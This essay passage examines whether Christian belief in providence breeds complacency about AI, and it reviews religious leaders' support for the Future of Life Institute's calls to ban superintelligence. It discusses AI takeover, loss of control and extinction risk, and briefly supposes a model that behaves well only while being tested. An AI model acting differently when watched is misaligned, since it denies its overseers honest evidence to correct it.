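Critics suspect that belief in providence makes people complacent. They can cite the 2019 Statement, which says that Christians "must not fear the future", as quoted in The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*. They can also cite Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in South Carolina, who expects AI to serve the evil regime in Revelation. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article Mint carried as *AI has a god problem*, that this "doesn't scare me", because he is ready for the rapture, when he expects Christ to take believers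 off the earth. Hutchinson also opposes slowing AI down, but his stated reason is competition with China, which many atheists also cite, and he warns his congregation that people could misuse the technology.

Acts 27 contains a good reply to the charge. Paul is on a ship in a storm and tells everyone aboard that God has promised to save their lives. When the sailors try to slip away in the small boat, he warns the soldiers that they can't be saved unless the sailors stay. Paul evidently believes that God will keep the promise by means of people who know how to handle a ship. (They all survive, but they lose the ship.)

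In Esther 4:14, Mordecai tells Queen Esther that if she keeps silent, help for the Jews will come from somewhere else, but she and her family will perish. She is accountable for her part even though the outcome doesn't depend on her. This answers, in principle, a critic who might ask why any particular person should bother if God will find someone to do what is needed. In practice, someone certain that humanity will survive has less reason to spend money on preventing extinction, and would have to be motivated by duty or by the harm that AI could do short of extinction.

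Surveys don't settle whether belief in providence makes people complacent. About six in ten Protestant churchgoers appear to be concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, since Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* reports that 28 per cent say they aren't and 11 per cent aren't sure. That isn't complacency, but the question was about their religion, not an AI takeover.

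### What theology can't supply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Inc. Russia. His figure may be little better than a guess, but other people can dispute it, and a government can use it to compare the risk from AI with the risk from pandemics. Theologians have no such figure, since a doctrine of dominion implies that displacing humans would be wrong without implying that it is likely.

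The doctrine also does not help anyone build a safer machine. Archbishop Paul Coakley, the president of the US bishops' conference, called AI "a faint reflection of human intelligence" and argued that because God made humans in his image, AI is "ours to guide and correct" (WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*). An engineer whose model behaves well only while she is testing it already agrees that she should correct it, but she wants to know how.

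The biggest drawback of theological arguments is that many people don't accept their premises. Atheists and most Buddhists don't believe that God gave humans an office. Leaders who want a law or a treaty need their support, so they have a good reason to leave the doctrine out.

### Religious leaders and the secular case

On 21 May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published an open letter to Donald Trump opposing "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also asked for an advisory council that included religious people. The letter is on the website of a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration and Moore served on his evangelical board during the 2016 campaign, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the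 AI Debate*.

The signatories make the secular argument against superhuman AI. They cite warnings from AI researchers, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and never mention dominion or the image of God. They invoke providence only to explain why Trump is president, telling him God has positioned him "for such a time as this". The phrase comes from Mordecai's speech to Esther, but they leave out his warning that she will perish if she stays silent. One signatory, Ted Peters, thinks AI systems have no inner life, so he evidently believes that people could lose control to something without one.

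Moore and Rodriguez also wanted America to win the AI race: "There is no alternative. We must win." This is in tension with the hope of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* that his company needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", as Palladium reports. Pastors who don't sell AI models can still want their country to have the best ones.

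Five months later Moore signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported developing it. The preamble lists disempowerment, loss of control and possible extinction among the dangers, and makes no theological argument.

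Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists other religious signatories, including Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, the papal adviser. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, but didn't explain why. Hardin also reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, but gives no figures by religion.

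The day after the Statement appeared, Kim and Moore joined Jewish and other Christian leaders in Rome to sign a declaration that AI must stay under human control (Christian Daily, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). Kim later summed up his reason for signing it in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026): "We must shape AI before it shapes us."

In *God, Humanity and AI*, an essay on a Seventh-day Adventist website, Jones (2025) tries to combine the two kinds of argument. He predicts that companies' pursuit of AI that replaces people, and the "inevitable ceding of control", will disempower humanity, citing the Future of Life Institute and the research organisation RAND. His religious material instead concerns people who revere their phones, chatbots that speak as Jesus, and AI persuasive enough to threaten religious freedom. The point about religious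 freedom is a useful addition, because a community that wants to live without AI needs the freedom to refuse it. But the licences and safety standards he recommends would have little point if ceding control were inevitable.

The Future of Life Institute hosted the 2025 letter and organised the Statement. It also supports a programme to teach clergy about AI's risks (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*, 2025), and its religion project convened a meeting on the encyclical in June 2026 (Vish and Khan, *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, 2026). These ties make the religious leaders' agreement with the Future of Life Institute poor evidence that theologians and AI researchers reached the same conclusion independently, though they don't imply that the leaders are insincere.

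In September 2026, more than a dozen American Catholic bishops went to Congress to ask for limits on AI, after meeting technology companies and setting up a task force to carry out Pope Leo's vision, according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*. They asked for laws that atheists could also support for their own reasons.

The Statement's secular wording omits the one objection that only a believer has. The country that votes every ten years to keep its AI could meet both of the Statement's conditions, because its scientists agree that the AI is controllable and 95 per cent of its voters want it. Benanti, who thinks people must never let AI become humanity's master, would presumably still object. He could do so without contradicting the Statement, which requires only that the ban last at least until both conditions are met, so he can also want a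 third condition.
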